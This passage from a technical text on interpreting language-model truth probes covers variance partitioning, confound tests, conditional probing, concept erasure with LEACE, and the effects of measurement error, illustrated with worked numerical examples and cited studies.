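A predictor's unique share depends on which other predictors are in the regression. Without confidence, the unique share of truth would have been R²(TH) − R²(H) = 0.076. Adding confidence moves 0.014 of that into common(TC). A fourth predictor, such as the particular user's belief, could reduce truth's unique share further. It would also increase the number of shares from seven to 15, and a fifth would increase it to 31. Nathans and colleagues warn that shares involving many predictors become hard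 to interpret, which is a good reason to include only rival predictors that someone has seriously proposed.

Very small unique shares can also arise by chance, because adding any column to a regression, even one of random numbers, raises R-squared slightly. A random third column in place of confidence would add about 0.003 on average with 100 statements and 0.0003 with 1,000. Confidence's unique share of 0.008 would be weak evidence of a real contribution in the smaller data set but fairly strong evidence in the larger one. Truth's unique share of 0.062 is well above the chance level in both.

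### How a strong detector can have a small unique truth share

Papers on truth probes usually report AUROC, not R-squared, so a conversion between them is useful. The conversion below assumes that half the statements are true and that the scores of true and false statements are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Let d be the distance between the two mean scores, divided by that standard deviation.

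Each class average then lies d/2 from the overall average, so the difference between classes contributes d²/4 to the variance of the scores. The variation within each class contributes 1. Truth therefore explains a share of (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4), which equals d² / (d² + 4), and its correlation with the score is the square root:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

To get the AUROC, draw one true and one false statement at random and subtract the false statement's score from the true one's. The difference has an average of d and a variance of 2, and the AUROC is the chance that it is positive:

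AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Solving the first equation for d gives d = 2r / √(1 − r²). For the probe in the example, r = 0.7, so d = 1.96 and the AUROC is Φ(1.386), or about 0.92.

Most researchers would call that a strong detector, yet its unique truth share is 0.062. AUROC fully counts separation that comes from consensus. Suppose a probe's score were the model's estimate of how many people believe the claim. In this data set, the score would correlate at 0.6 with truth, which under the same assumptions means an AUROC of about 0.86, but its unique truth share would be exactly zero.

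A small unique share also doesn't show that a probe ignores truth. If a probe's scores were truth plus random noise, with the same 0.7 correlation with truth and therefore the same AUROC, they would still correlate with consensus (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) and confidence (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), because true statements in this data set tend to be popular and confidently held.

| Share | Probe from the example | Probe that follows only truth, with noise |
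|---|---|---|
| U(T) | 0.062 | 0.299 |
| U(H) | 0.151 | 0 |
| U(C) | 0.008 | 0 |
| common(TH) | 0.152 | 0.069 |
| common(TC) | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| common(HC) | 0.075 | 0 |
| common(THC) | 0.263 | 0.107 |
| R²(THC) | 0.724 | 0.490 |

Even for the pure truth probe, 39 percent of the variance that truth explains is shared, because consensus and confidence together explain 39 percent of the variance in the truth labels. The example probe's unique share for truth should therefore be compared with the pure truth probe's 0.299 rather than 0.49, and it is about a fifth of 0.299. The unique share of consensus also differs between the probes, at zero for the pure truth probe and 0.151 for the example probe.

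The conversion changes when the classes are unbalanced. If a share q of the statements is true, the correlation becomes

r = d√(q(1 − q)) / √(1 + d²q(1 − q))

If d stays at 1.96 but only 10 percent of statements are true, the probe would rank true statements above false ones just as well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but the correlation would fall from 0.70 to 0.51 and R²(T) from 0.49 to 0.26. Comparing shares from data sets with different proportions of true statements can therefore suggest a difference between probes that doesn't exist.

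### What a common share means

The largest share in the example, common(THC) = 0.263, is variance that truth, consensus or confidence could each explain alone. It does not show that the probe combines the three, because a probe that tracks only one of them would also have a common share, as the pure truth probe does.

Capraro and Capraro warn against confusing common shares with interactions. A probe would show an interaction if being both true and popular raised a claim's score by more than the two properties add separately. To test for this, a researcher has to add the product T × H to the regression as a predictor. The seven shares here come from regressions without such products, and they describe only overlap.

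When predictors overlap, their unique shares can understate how much the regression depends on them as a group. In the example, U(T) and U(H) add up to 0.212, but removing truth and consensus together reduces the explained variance by 0.364. The difference is common(TH), which is lost only when both are removed because either predictor can account for it without the other.

Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, found both large overlap and this kind of underestimate in real data. They used two sets of predictors, rather than two single columns, to predict brain activity in seven people listening to stories. One set was the activations of the language model LLaMA2-7B. The other, SCRIBE, consisted of 65 scores per word for properties of its meaning, such as how closely it relates to faces, music or fear. They fitted each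 set alone and then both together, and measured explained variance on a story not used in the fitting.

On their own, the activations explained 0.039 of the variance and SCRIBE explained 0.028. Together they explained 0.039. The common share, which either could explain, was 0.028, or 71 percent of what the activations explained and 98 percent of what SCRIBE explained. Only 0.0007 was unique to SCRIBE. When the researchers removed SCRIBE's properties one at a time, removing even the most influential one reduced the common share by only about 3 percent. Removing the top 20 together reduced it by 27 percent, while their separate effects added up to 17 percent.

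Kolling and Toneva say that much of the match between the activations and the brain is "associated with" information about meaning. A common share can't support a stronger claim, because the activations might predict brain activity by encoding these 65 properties or by encoding something else that varies with them. The researchers also caution that part of the activations' unique share, 0.011, may come from longer context, since LLaMA2-7B had at least 256 preceding words and SCRIBE had ten tokens.

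The same caution applies to a truth probe, because U(T) contains everything that varies with the truth label but not with the measures of consensus and confidence, which could include expert opinion. A unique truth share of 0.062 is therefore evidence that consensus and confidence, as measured, are not the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence that truth itself accounts for that share.

Common shares can be small. Capraro and Capraro used three attitudes to mathematics to predict a combined score for geometry and spatial reasoning among 287 sixth-grade students. The attitudes explained 24.2 percent of the variance, and 18.8 percentage points of that were unique to the students' self-confidence. One common share was slightly negative. A later section explains negative shares, which a diagram of overlapping circles cannot show.

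### Rules for dividing the common shares

Seven shares are awkward to report, and many researchers would like a single number for each predictor. Several methods provide this by dividing up the common shares. The most widely used averages over every order in which the predictors could enter the regression. In the example, what truth adds depends heavily on its position:

| Predictors already in the regression | What truth adds to R-squared |
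|---|---|
| None | 0.490 |
| Confidence | 0.213 |
| Consensus | 0.076 |
| Consensus and confidence | 0.062 |

Truth comes first in two of the six possible orders, last in two, and second in the other two, one for each middle row. Its average is therefore (2 × 0.490 + 0.213 + 0.076 + 2 × 0.062) / 6 = 0.232. The same calculation gives 0.352 for consensus and 0.140 for confidence, and the three averages add up to 0.724.

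Researchers have invented this average several times. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, shows that two of the best-known versions, dominance analysis and Shapley regression, give identical numbers. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. In regression, the predictors are the members and R-squared is the winnings. The convention is easier to see in an equivalent rule from Lai and Peres-Neto's *Hierarchical Partitioning for Canonical Analysis*, which divides each common share equally among the predictors involved. Truth gets its unique 0.062, half of 0.152, half of 0.014 and a third of 0.263, which again comes to 0.232.

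Dominance analysis also compares predictors in pairs. One predictor completely dominates another if it adds more to R-squared whatever other predictors are present. In the example, consensus completely dominates truth because it adds more both without confidence in the regression (0.640 against 0.490) and with it (0.303 against 0.213). This is a stronger finding than a higher average, because it holds in both cases. It still shows only which variable predicts the score better, and truth could add less just because its measure is noisy.

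The data do not require an equal division. Grömping compares it with proportional marginal variance decomposition, which also averages over the orders in which predictors can be added, but gives more weight to orders whose first predictors already explain most of the variance. In the example, the order that adds consensus, then truth, then confidence gets 64 percent of the weight. A third rule, which John Pratt defended in 1987, multiplies each predictor's regression coefficient by its correlation with the outcome.

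| Rule | Truth | Consensus | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division (Shapley, dominance analysis) | 0.232 | 0.352 | 0.140 |
| Proportional marginal variance decomposition | 0.176 | 0.527 | 0.021 |
| Weight times correlation | 0.223 | 0.431 | 0.071 |

All three rules divide the same 0.724 (apart from rounding) and rank the predictors in the same order, but confidence gets almost seven times as much credit under equal division as under the proportional rule. Redell (2019), in *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models*, says that the Shapley method "fairly allocates" explained variance. The method is fair in the sense that it follows from reasonable-sounding conditions for sharing a reward, but those conditions contain no information about what a probe reads from the activations.

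Equal division can be misleading, as it is for the probe that tracks only perceived consensus. Truth and confidence each have a unique share of zero and a regression weight of zero, but equal division assigns each 0.14 of the variance because it includes part of what they share with consensus. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that the probe was 14 percent sensitive to truth. The proportional rule assigns truth and confidence zero, as its inventor, Barry Feldman, intended.

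A predictor with zero weight should sometimes still get a share of the explained variance. Grömping draws two causal diagrams that lead to the same regression. In one, a predictor influences the outcome only through the other predictors, so its weight is zero although changing it would change the outcome. In the other, one of the other predictors influences all the other variables, and the predictor with zero weight has no influence. Suppose T stands for model belief. A model might form a belief and then estimate what people think partly from that belief, or it might take its beliefs from what people say. A probe that read only the estimate could produce the same correlations either way, but belief would influence its score only in the first case.

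All three rules use only the correlations among the score and the predictors. If two mechanisms produce the same correlations, each rule allocates variance identically for both, so none of the rules can show where a common share came from.

In a later review, *Variable importance in regression models* (2015), Grömping concludes that measures of this kind still have no convincing theoretical basis. She compared many of them on fertility data from 182 Swiss provinces. The measures agreed on the most important of five predictors but gave widely different shares to the one most of them ranked second. She considers some of them useful for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject.

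Grömping is also unenthusiastic about commonality analysis, arguing that effort is better spent on a proper causal model than on extra detail in a crude method. This is a fair objection if the aim is to rank predictors. For truth probes, though, the extra detail is useful because researchers can see from the size of the common shares how much of a probe's apparent success the data set can't attribute to a single predictor. Dividing those shares equally among the predictors would turn the example's 0.062 into 0.232 and hide that uncertainty.

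## Applying the partition to scores, labels and activations

The previous section's partition treated the probe score as the outcome. A researcher can also make truth the outcome and use the score as a predictor, or use the activations as predictors without a probe. These regressions look similar but measure different things, and how useful a probe looks can depend on which one is used.

| Question | Outcome | Predictors |
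|---|---|---|
| What does the score follow? | Probe score | Truth, consensus, confidence |
| Does the score add information about truth? | Truth | Score, consensus, confidence |
| Do the activations contain information about truth beyond the rivals? | Truth | Activations, consensus, confidence |

### What a score follows and what it adds

A regression with the score as its outcome shows what the probe measures. Someone who already has estimates of consensus and confidence may care more about whether the score helps distinguish true statements from false ones, which requires a regression with truth as its outcome.

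The partial correlation between score and truth links the two regressions. To compute it, a researcher regresses the score on consensus and confidence and keeps the residuals, meaning the part of the score that those two predictors leave unexplained. The researcher then does the same for truth. The partial correlation r is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. If R²_S(HC) is the share of variance in the score that consensus and confidence explain, and R²_T(HC) is the share of variance in truth that they explain, then

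truth's unique share of the score = r² × (1 − R²_S(HC))

what the score adds to explained variance in truth = r² × (1 − R²_T(HC))

In the invented example, consensus and confidence explain 0.6625 of the variance in the score and 0.3906 of the variance in truth, and r² is 0.1825. Truth uniquely explains 0.1825 × 0.3375 = 0.062 of the variance in the score. The score uniquely explains 0.1825 × 0.6094 = 0.111 of the variance in truth, which raises the total explained from 39.1 to 50.2 percent. Both quantities are zero when r is zero, so either regression can show that a score has no linear relation to truth beyond what consensus and confidence explain. Otherwise, the two quantities can differ widely.

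| Probe | Truth's unique share of the score | What the score adds to explained variance in truth |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from the example | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Follows only truth, with noise | 0.299 | 0.225 |
| Consensus plus a trace of truth | 0.005 | 0.609 |
| Follows only consensus | 0 | 0 |

The score in the third row is H + 0.1T, with no noise. Almost all of its variance comes from consensus, so it would be a poor truth probe on its own. But anyone who knows H can subtract it and recover T exactly. In practice, slight noise in the score or the consensus column would hide the small contribution from T, but the example shows that a score can be informative about truth while mostly measuring something else.

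A researcher who runs only the regression with truth as the outcome might make the reverse mistake and conclude that consensus hardly matters. In that regression, the example probe's score has a unique share of 0.111 and consensus has one of only 0.002. Consensus adds little to the prediction of truth because the score already contains most of what consensus could contribute. Only the regression with the score as the outcome can show that the probe follows consensus, which has the largest unique share of the score (0.151).

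### Explained deviance for true-or-false outcomes

Ordinary regression is a poor fit when the outcome is a truth label, because it can predict values below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this, and explained deviance takes the place of R-squared:

explained deviance = 1 − deviance(model) / deviance(null)

Deviance is twice the sum of the logistic losses, which researchers also use to fit probes. The null model uses no predictors and gives every statement the same probability of being true, equal to the share of true statements in the training data. If half the statements are true, its average loss is 0.693.

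Suppose a logistic regression on consensus and confidence has an average loss of 0.45, and adding the probe score reduces it to 0.38. The explained deviance is 1 − 0.45/0.693 = 0.35 without the score and 1 − 0.38/0.693 = 0.45 with it, so the score adds 0.10. The seven formulas for dividing explained variance also work with explained deviance, but the link through the partial correlation is then only approximate.

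The losses should come from held-out statements. Adding a predictor can never increase the loss on the data used for fitting, but it can on new data, so a useless score will sometimes get a slightly negative unique share. The probe must also not have been trained on these statements. A linear probe with 4,096 activations can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 statements perfectly, even a random one, so its scores on its training statements would simply repeat the labels.

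Related statements must also stay in the same fold. Folds are the parts of a dataset that researchers divide between training and testing, changing the division each round. If "The earth orbits the sun" is in the training data and a paraphrase is in the test data, a probe can do well because it was trained on the same fact. He, Li and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution with images in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, keeping all pictures of one person in one fold.

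A researcher who prefers AUROC can roughly separate truth from consensus by comparing only statements with similar consensus. Suppose 80 percent of true statements and 20 percent of false ones are popular, and a probe detects only popularity. In 64 percent of true-false pairs, the true statement is popular and the false one is not, so the probe ranks the pair correctly. It ranks 4 percent of pairs backwards and ties on the other 32 percent. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Its AUROC is only 0.50 when computed separately within the popular statements or within the unpopular ones.

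*Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2020) proposed using truth, or whatever a model predicts, as the outcome in this way. A confound is a variable that is associated with both the inputs and the target and that a researcher wants to exclude. In brain imaging, which the paper studies, a model that seems to detect a disease may be detecting head motion or the make of scanner. For a truth probe, consensus and confidence are confounds. The method divides the performance of the finished predictions into a part that the confounds could explain and a part independent of them, without changing the images or the model.

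This approach suits truth probes because it needs one column for the score instead of thousands for the activations, and because the score reflects everything the probe learned, however it learned it. But the adjustment for the rivals must be flexible enough. If the relationship between truth and consensus is curved and the regression fits only a straight line, a score that follows the curve will get credit for information about truth that consensus already provides. Dinga and colleagues therefore allow a non-parametric adjustment, which does not assume a particular shape.

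### Testing whether a probe depends on a rival

A unique share measures size, and a researcher may also want to know whether it could be zero. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, offers two tests for finished predictions. Applied to a truth probe with consensus as the rival, they work as follows:

| Test | Hypothesis that it can reject | What a small p-value means |
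|---|---|---|
| Partial confounder test | Among statements with the same truth label, the score is unrelated to consensus | The probe responds to consensus, at least in part |
| Full confounder test | Among statements with the same consensus, the score is unrelated to truth | Consensus alone does not explain the probe's success |

Ideally, a truth probe's p-value is small enough to reject the null hypothesis in the full test but not in the partial test.

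The partial test first estimates how consensus is distributed among true statements and among false ones. It then shuffles the consensus values. Two true statements can swap values freely, but a true statement and a false one swap with a probability that depends on how plausible the result is under the estimated distributions. The shuffled consensus column keeps its relation to truth but loses any further relation to the score. After about a thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled columns that explain the score at least as well as the real one. The full test instead shuffles the truth labels while preserving their relation to consensus.

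Checking the partial rank correlation would be simpler, but Spisak found in simulations that it produced too many false alarms even when the data departed only slightly from a normal distribution. Truth probes are likely to have this problem because their scores often form two clusters. Spisak's own test makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it needs a good model of how consensus depends on truth. It also became unreliable when the simulated distributions were extremely skewed.

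In the simulations, with 1,000 cases, the partial test detected a confound responsible for about 4 percent of the variance in the predictions at least 94 percent of the time. With 100 cases, it detected a confound responsible for about 12 percent of the variance 75 to 98 percent of the time.

Spisak applied the test to a model that diagnosed autism from the brain scans of 866 people at many imaging centres. The centre explained 16.9 percent of the variance in the model's predictions, while diagnosis explained only 12.6 percent. Yet the centre explained just 1.9 percent of the variance in diagnosis. COMBAT, a standard correction method, reduced the centre's share of the variance in predictions to 5 percent, but the test still detected an influence (p = 0.009), so researchers who correct a probe for a rival should test the corrected probe too.

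A truth probe's score may follow at least two other variables, consensus and confidence, and the full test has to hold both constant at once. Running it separately for each is not enough, because a score equal to consensus plus confidence would pass both tests. With only one held constant, the score would still follow truth through the other. Even when both are held constant, a small p-value does not show that truth has a large unique share. With enough statements, the full test would reject its null hypothesis for both the example probe, with a unique share of 0.062, and the pure truth probe, with 0.299.

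### Decoding truth beyond the rivals

A probe may score poorly because its training data did not separate truth from consensus, even if the activations contain information about truth. To investigate this, a researcher has to train new probes on the activations.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows why it can mislead to compare the accuracy of a probe trained on the activations with that of a probe trained on a baseline, such as consensus and confidence. Take the earlier case in which following common opinion is 95 percent accurate on 1,000 statements, and suppose that the activations indicate truth only for the 50 on which opinion is wrong. A probe on these activations gets those 50 right and has to guess the rest, so its accuracy is about 52.5 percent. This is 42.5 points below the baseline, even though the activations contain exactly the information the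 baseline lacks.

Conditional probing corrects this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe gets only the baseline, and the other gets the baseline and the activations. The result is the difference in their performance:

conditional performance = Perf(baseline and activations) − Perf(baseline)

In the example, the combined probe can predict from opinion except where the activations outweigh it, so it is 100 percent accurate and the activations add 5 points. If performance is measured by logistic loss on held-out statements, the difference estimates what Hewitt and colleagues call conditional V-information, the information that probes of a given type can extract from the activations beyond the baseline. Dividing this difference by the null model's loss gives the unique share of deviance.

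The choice of comparison changed a result about ELMo, a language model from 2018. Researchers had found that its first contextual layer contained more information about parts of speech than its second. Hewitt and colleagues reproduced this with the ordinary comparison, in which the first layer exceeded the model's input layer by 0.20 bits per word and the second by 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers was information that the word alone already provided.

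Conditional probing also addresses a warning in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte) against controlling for a confound by adding it to a decoder's inputs, as researchers do in ordinary regression. Regression gives each predictor its own coefficient, but researchers usually judge a decoder by one overall figure, which a useful confound simply raises. Subtracting the performance of the confounds alone solves this problem.

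A positive result shows that a new probe, trained on these labels, can find information about truth that the baseline lacks. It doesn't show that an existing probe or the model itself uses this information.

### Regressing a rival out of the activations

The methods so far leave the activations unchanged. Another approach is to remove the rival from them and check whether a probe can still find truth. The most common way, which Snoek and colleagues call confound regression, treats each activation separately. For activation h_j and consensus H, the researcher fits

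h_j = a_j + b_j H + e_j

and replaces h_j with the residual e_j. The residuals have no linear relation to consensus in the data used for the fit, so a linear probe trained on those data can't use them to detect consensus.

Snoek and colleagues tested confound regression by predicting the gender of 217 people from brain scans while controlling for brain size, which correlates strongly with gender. They expected accuracy to fall but stay above chance. When they fitted the regressions on the whole data set, accuracy fell significantly below chance in some cases, because the procedure had left a weaker relation between scans and gender than chance alone would produce. If an activation has almost no correlation with the target in the whole data set, any chance positive correlation in the training part must be offset by a negative one in the test part. A decoder that learns the training correlation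 will then do worse than guessing on the test part.

The team then repeated the regression within each fold, estimating a_j and b_j only from the training part and applying them to the test part, which gave plausible results. They also tried discarding participants until brain size and gender were no longer correlated. This made accuracy too high, because it tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. Deleting statements until truth and consensus are uncorrelated could inflate accuracy in the same way.

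Dinga and colleagues argue that regressing confounds out of each input separately is insufficient, because a model can learn information about the confounds that regression can't remove. In their real and simulated data, this adjustment sometimes produced false positives where adjusting the predictions did not. If consensus is regressed out of each activation, the residuals have no linear relation to it, but the spread of one activation or the relation between two can still differ between popular and unpopular statements. A nonlinear probe can use these differences.

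Regressing out a confound can even add information about it to the inputs. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Confound-Leakage* with an extreme test that used the target itself as the confound. A small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 at predicting which bank customers would open a deposit account. Regressing the target out of every input should have lowered the AUROC, but it rose to 0.98. It also reached 0.98 when the researchers shuffled the inputs before the regression, which destroyed any real relation to the target.

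One cause of leakage is subtracting each group's average from a binary input. Suppose an input is 1 for 30 percent of one group and 31 percent of another, and 0 for everyone else. Subtracting the averages turns 0 and 1 into −0.30 and 0.70 in the first group and −0.31 and 0.69 in the second. The inputs have barely changed, but their exact values now reveal the group. Hamdan and colleagues found similar leakage with skewed continuous inputs. It affects linear models much less than decision trees or small neural networks, which some researchers have used as truth probes.

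Better performance after removing a rival is a warning sign of leakage, but it can also come from removing noise. Noise removal may explain why, in one of Spisak's data sets, regressing out the scanning period raised the explained variance in predicted intelligence from 9.5 to 11.4 percent in a linear model. Shuffling the activations before the regression helps to distinguish leakage from noise removal, since any predictive success that remains must come from leakage. However, this check can miss leakage, as it did in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations.

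### Erasing consensus can erase truth

Confound regression needs a measured value of the rival for every statement, including new ones. Concept erasure needs these values only during fitting, after which the same transformation works on any activations. An early erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until a new classifier can't detect the concept.

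INLP can remove a lot of information besides the concept. *LEACE* (2023) compared it with a newer, more precise method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). The test erased parts of speech from BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional activations. INLP had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still detect parts of speech better than chance. LEACE removed only 17. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of method also changed where in the model parts of speech appeared to matter most.

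LEACE relies on a theorem about when linear classifiers fail. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the activations have the same average for every value of the concept, which is equivalent to a covariance of zero. LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves this. For one rival, such as consensus, its formula reduces to

erased h = h − v × Ĥ / var(Ĥ)

Here v contains the covariance of each activation with consensus, and Ĥ is the best linear prediction of consensus from the activations, with its mean subtracted. Confound regression has the same form but uses the measured consensus in place of Ĥ. LEACE also works for a continuous quantity like perceived consensus, but its guarantee then covers only predictions judged by squared error.

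When truth and consensus are correlated, even this smallest change damages truth. Suppose the activations have one dimension for truth and another for consensus, each coded +1 or −1, and the two agree on 80 percent of statements, which gives a correlation of 0.6. A probe can read truth perfectly from the first dimension. Erasing consensus empties the second dimension and turns the first into T − 0.6H:

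| Statement | Truth dimension before | After erasing consensus |
|---|---|---|
| True and popular | +1 | +0.4 |
| True and unpopular | +1 | +1.6 |
| False and popular | −1 | −1.6 |
| False and unpopular | −1 | −0.4 |

Popular truths and unpopular falsehoods, which make up most of the data, have moved much closer together, so a little noise will now make them hard to tell apart. The share of variance in truth that a linear probe can explain has fallen from 1 to 0.64, because erasure assigns everything that truth and consensus share to consensus. Conditional probing avoids this because its probe gets consensus as a separate input and can add 0.6H back.

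He and colleagues prove that the damage is unavoidable. Popular statements are mostly true, so any score that depends only on truth must be higher on average for popular statements than for unpopular ones. Erasure makes these two averages equal. A linear score that still separates true from false must therefore be lower on average for popular statements within the true statements, the false statements or both, as it is in the table. Consensus then remains readable among statements with the same truth label.

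One test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment. Tubes appeared in 1,423 images, and 1,253 of those also showed a collapsed lung. LEACE reduced a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the information about the lung survived in a form that the linear probe couldn't use. Among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771.

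How much accuracy a probe loses after erasure depends on how closely the erased label is related to the one being predicted. In the original LEACE experiments, erasing gender from short biographies reduced accuracy at predicting profession only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. In He and colleagues' tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the loss was concentrated in the most strongly associated pairs. Truth and consensus are strongly associated in ordinary data sets, so erasing consensus could greatly reduce a truth probe's accuracy even if the probe had never relied on consensus. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of such reliance. If a linear probe can still predict truth after erasure, that is better evidence of a signal beyond measured consensus.

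He and colleagues also adapted LEACE to remove the concept only within each class. For a truth probe, this would mean erasing the differences between popular and unpopular truths and between popular and unpopular falsehoods, while keeping the overall difference between true and false. In the example above, truth would survive. If the activations contained only consensus, truth would disappear too, because the true-false difference would lie in the same direction. On the X-rays, the adapted method kept the linear probe's AUROC at 0.865. The method needs enough popular falsehoods and unpopular truths to estimate the directions, and it was least precise in the smallest group of X-rays, about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

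Both versions of LEACE constrain only linear probes. After LEACE had erased a facial attribute, linear classifiers detected it in new images with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. On the images used to fit the erasure, linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees. Measuring how much of the rival is left therefore requires testing on new data, with nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones.

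## How measurement error, suppression and mediation mislead the partition

In the invented examples so far, the columns for truth, consensus and confidence contain no error. In real data, a noisy consensus column can make a probe that follows only consensus seem to follow truth as well.

### How noise creates a unique share

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, but neither causes the other. In a simulated summer of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. A spurious relationship remained after this control in 92 percent of 10,000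 simulations.

They then calculated how often a standard significance test would wrongly indicate that a predictor contributes independently when a confound explains everything. A sound test would make this error 5 percent of the time.

| Sample size | Confound's correlation with predictor and outcome | False positives at reliability 0.8 | False positives at reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
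| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

More data makes the problem worse, because the noisy control leaves a real correlation that a larger sample detects more easily. The false positive rate can therefore approach 100 percent. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives usually peak at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because at very low reliability every observed correlation is too weak for the test to detect. This explanation applies only if the predictor of interest is noisy too. Truth labels are usually fairly accurate, so for a truth probe, a worse measure of consensus means a larger error.

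Take a probe that follows only perceived consensus (H), with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. Truth and consensus correlate at 0.6, so truth correlates with the score at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, entirely through consensus. The researcher has only a noisy measure, H*, with a reliability of 0.7. Noise multiplies each correlation with consensus by the square root of the reliability, 0.837, so H* correlates at 0.6693 with the score and at 0.5020 with truth. The formula for two predictors gives

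R²(TH*) = (0.48² + 0.6693² − 2 × 0.48 × 0.6693 × 0.5020) / (1 − 0.5020²) = 0.476

| Share | Consensus without noise | Consensus with reliability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to truth | 0 | 0.028 |
| Unique to consensus | 0.410 | 0.245 |
| Common | 0.230 | 0.203 |
| Total | 0.640 | 0.476 |

The regression attributes 2.8 percent of the variance in the scores to truth, although truth's real unique share is zero. With 2,000 independent statements, the t-statistic for truth would be about 10, far beyond any usual threshold for significance. With 100 statements it would be about 2.3, which is still significant at the 5 percent level.

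In general, if b is the correlation between score and consensus, ρ the correlation between truth and consensus, and α the reliability of the consensus measure, the false unique share for truth is

b²ρ²(1 − α)² / (1 − αρ²)

In the example, this comes to 0.003 at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.070 at 0.5.

Errors in the truth labels have the opposite effect, reducing the credit given to truth. If half the statements are true and a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, the labels correlate with truth at 1 − 2e. Their reliability is the square of this correlation, so it is 0.96 with one percent of labels wrong and 0.81 with five percent wrong. The human commonsense scores described earlier had an estimated reliability of 0.75. In most data sets the errors will probably favour truth on balance, though careless labelling could reverse this.

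Noise can also make one quantity look like two. Westfall and Yarkoni considered two measures of the same quantity, each with a reliability of 0.8, where the quantity itself correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 observations, both measures make significant unique contributions more than 65 percent of the time. Significant unique contributions from both consensus and confidence therefore don't prove that a probe responds to two separate properties.

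### Correcting for noise

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend latent-variable models, in particular structural equation models. These treat each measurement as a noisy indicator of an unobserved quantity and estimate how the unobserved quantities are related. For perceived consensus, the indicators could be the language model's answers to several wordings of the question, which also provide the reliability estimates described earlier.

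They tested this approach on 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. In theory, three of the traits, including extraversion, are essentially the same in both. But in ordinary regressions, both versions of a trait seemed to predict many behaviours independently of each other. These cases almost disappeared in the structural equation models.

A researcher with only one indicator can assume a reliability and see how the result changes. For the three-predictor example from earlier, in which truth had a unique share of 0.062, this means dividing each correlation with consensus by the square root of the assumed reliability and recalculating the shares:

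| Assumed reliability of consensus | Truth's unique share |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.062 |
| 0.9 | 0.041 |
| 0.8 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.0003 |

At a reliability of 0.69, the share is exactly zero. Below 0.64, the corrected correlation between consensus and the score would exceed 1, so the measure can't be that unreliable if the other assumptions hold. The example's evidence for truth therefore depends on measuring consensus fairly accurately. One of Westfall and Yarkoni's personality results failed this check. Both versions of agreeableness seemed to predict drug use independently only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92, but the estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

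These corrections normally assume classical error, meaning noise that averages zero and is independent of the true value and of everything else that affects the outcome. They also assume that the errors in different predictors are unrelated, which may not hold when researchers ask one model about both consensus and confidence. For example, a wording that inclines the model to say "yes" would raise both readings. *Variance as a predictor of health outcomes* (2022) points out that with several noisy predictors, the direction of the bias depends on how their errors correlate. An error that repeats across all the wordings also inflates the reliability estimate, so the correction will be too small.

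Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, show that a common remedy for measurement error overcorrects when measures are standardised (rescaled to have a variance of 1). The remedy uses one noisy measure as an "instrument" for another, so that the regression relies only on the variation they share. With one standardised predictor of reliability 0.7, ordinary regression underestimates the slope by 16 percent, while the uncorrected instrument method overestimates it by 20 percent. Jerzak and Jessee instead split the indicators into two sets, estimate the noise from how well the sets agree, and adjust for the rescaling.

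They also criticise a popular method that repeats the regression on many random draws of the predictor and averages the results. Each draw contains extra noise, so the slope is usually further from the true value than if the researcher had ignored measurement error. For the same reason, a researcher who samples a model's consensus estimate ten times should average the ten readings before running the regression, rather than run ten regressions and average the shares.

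Two simpler corrections require knowing only the size of the error. Regression calibration takes the variance in the predictor that the other predictors don't explain, and divides the estimated slope by the share of that variance that is not noise. Simulation-extrapolation adds more and more artificial noise, records how the slope shrinks, and projects the trend back to zero noise. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) compared the two in simulations where the error variance was known. The median bias was 0.8 percent for regression calibration and −19 percent for simulation-extrapolation. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 95 percent and 85 percent of the time, respectively.

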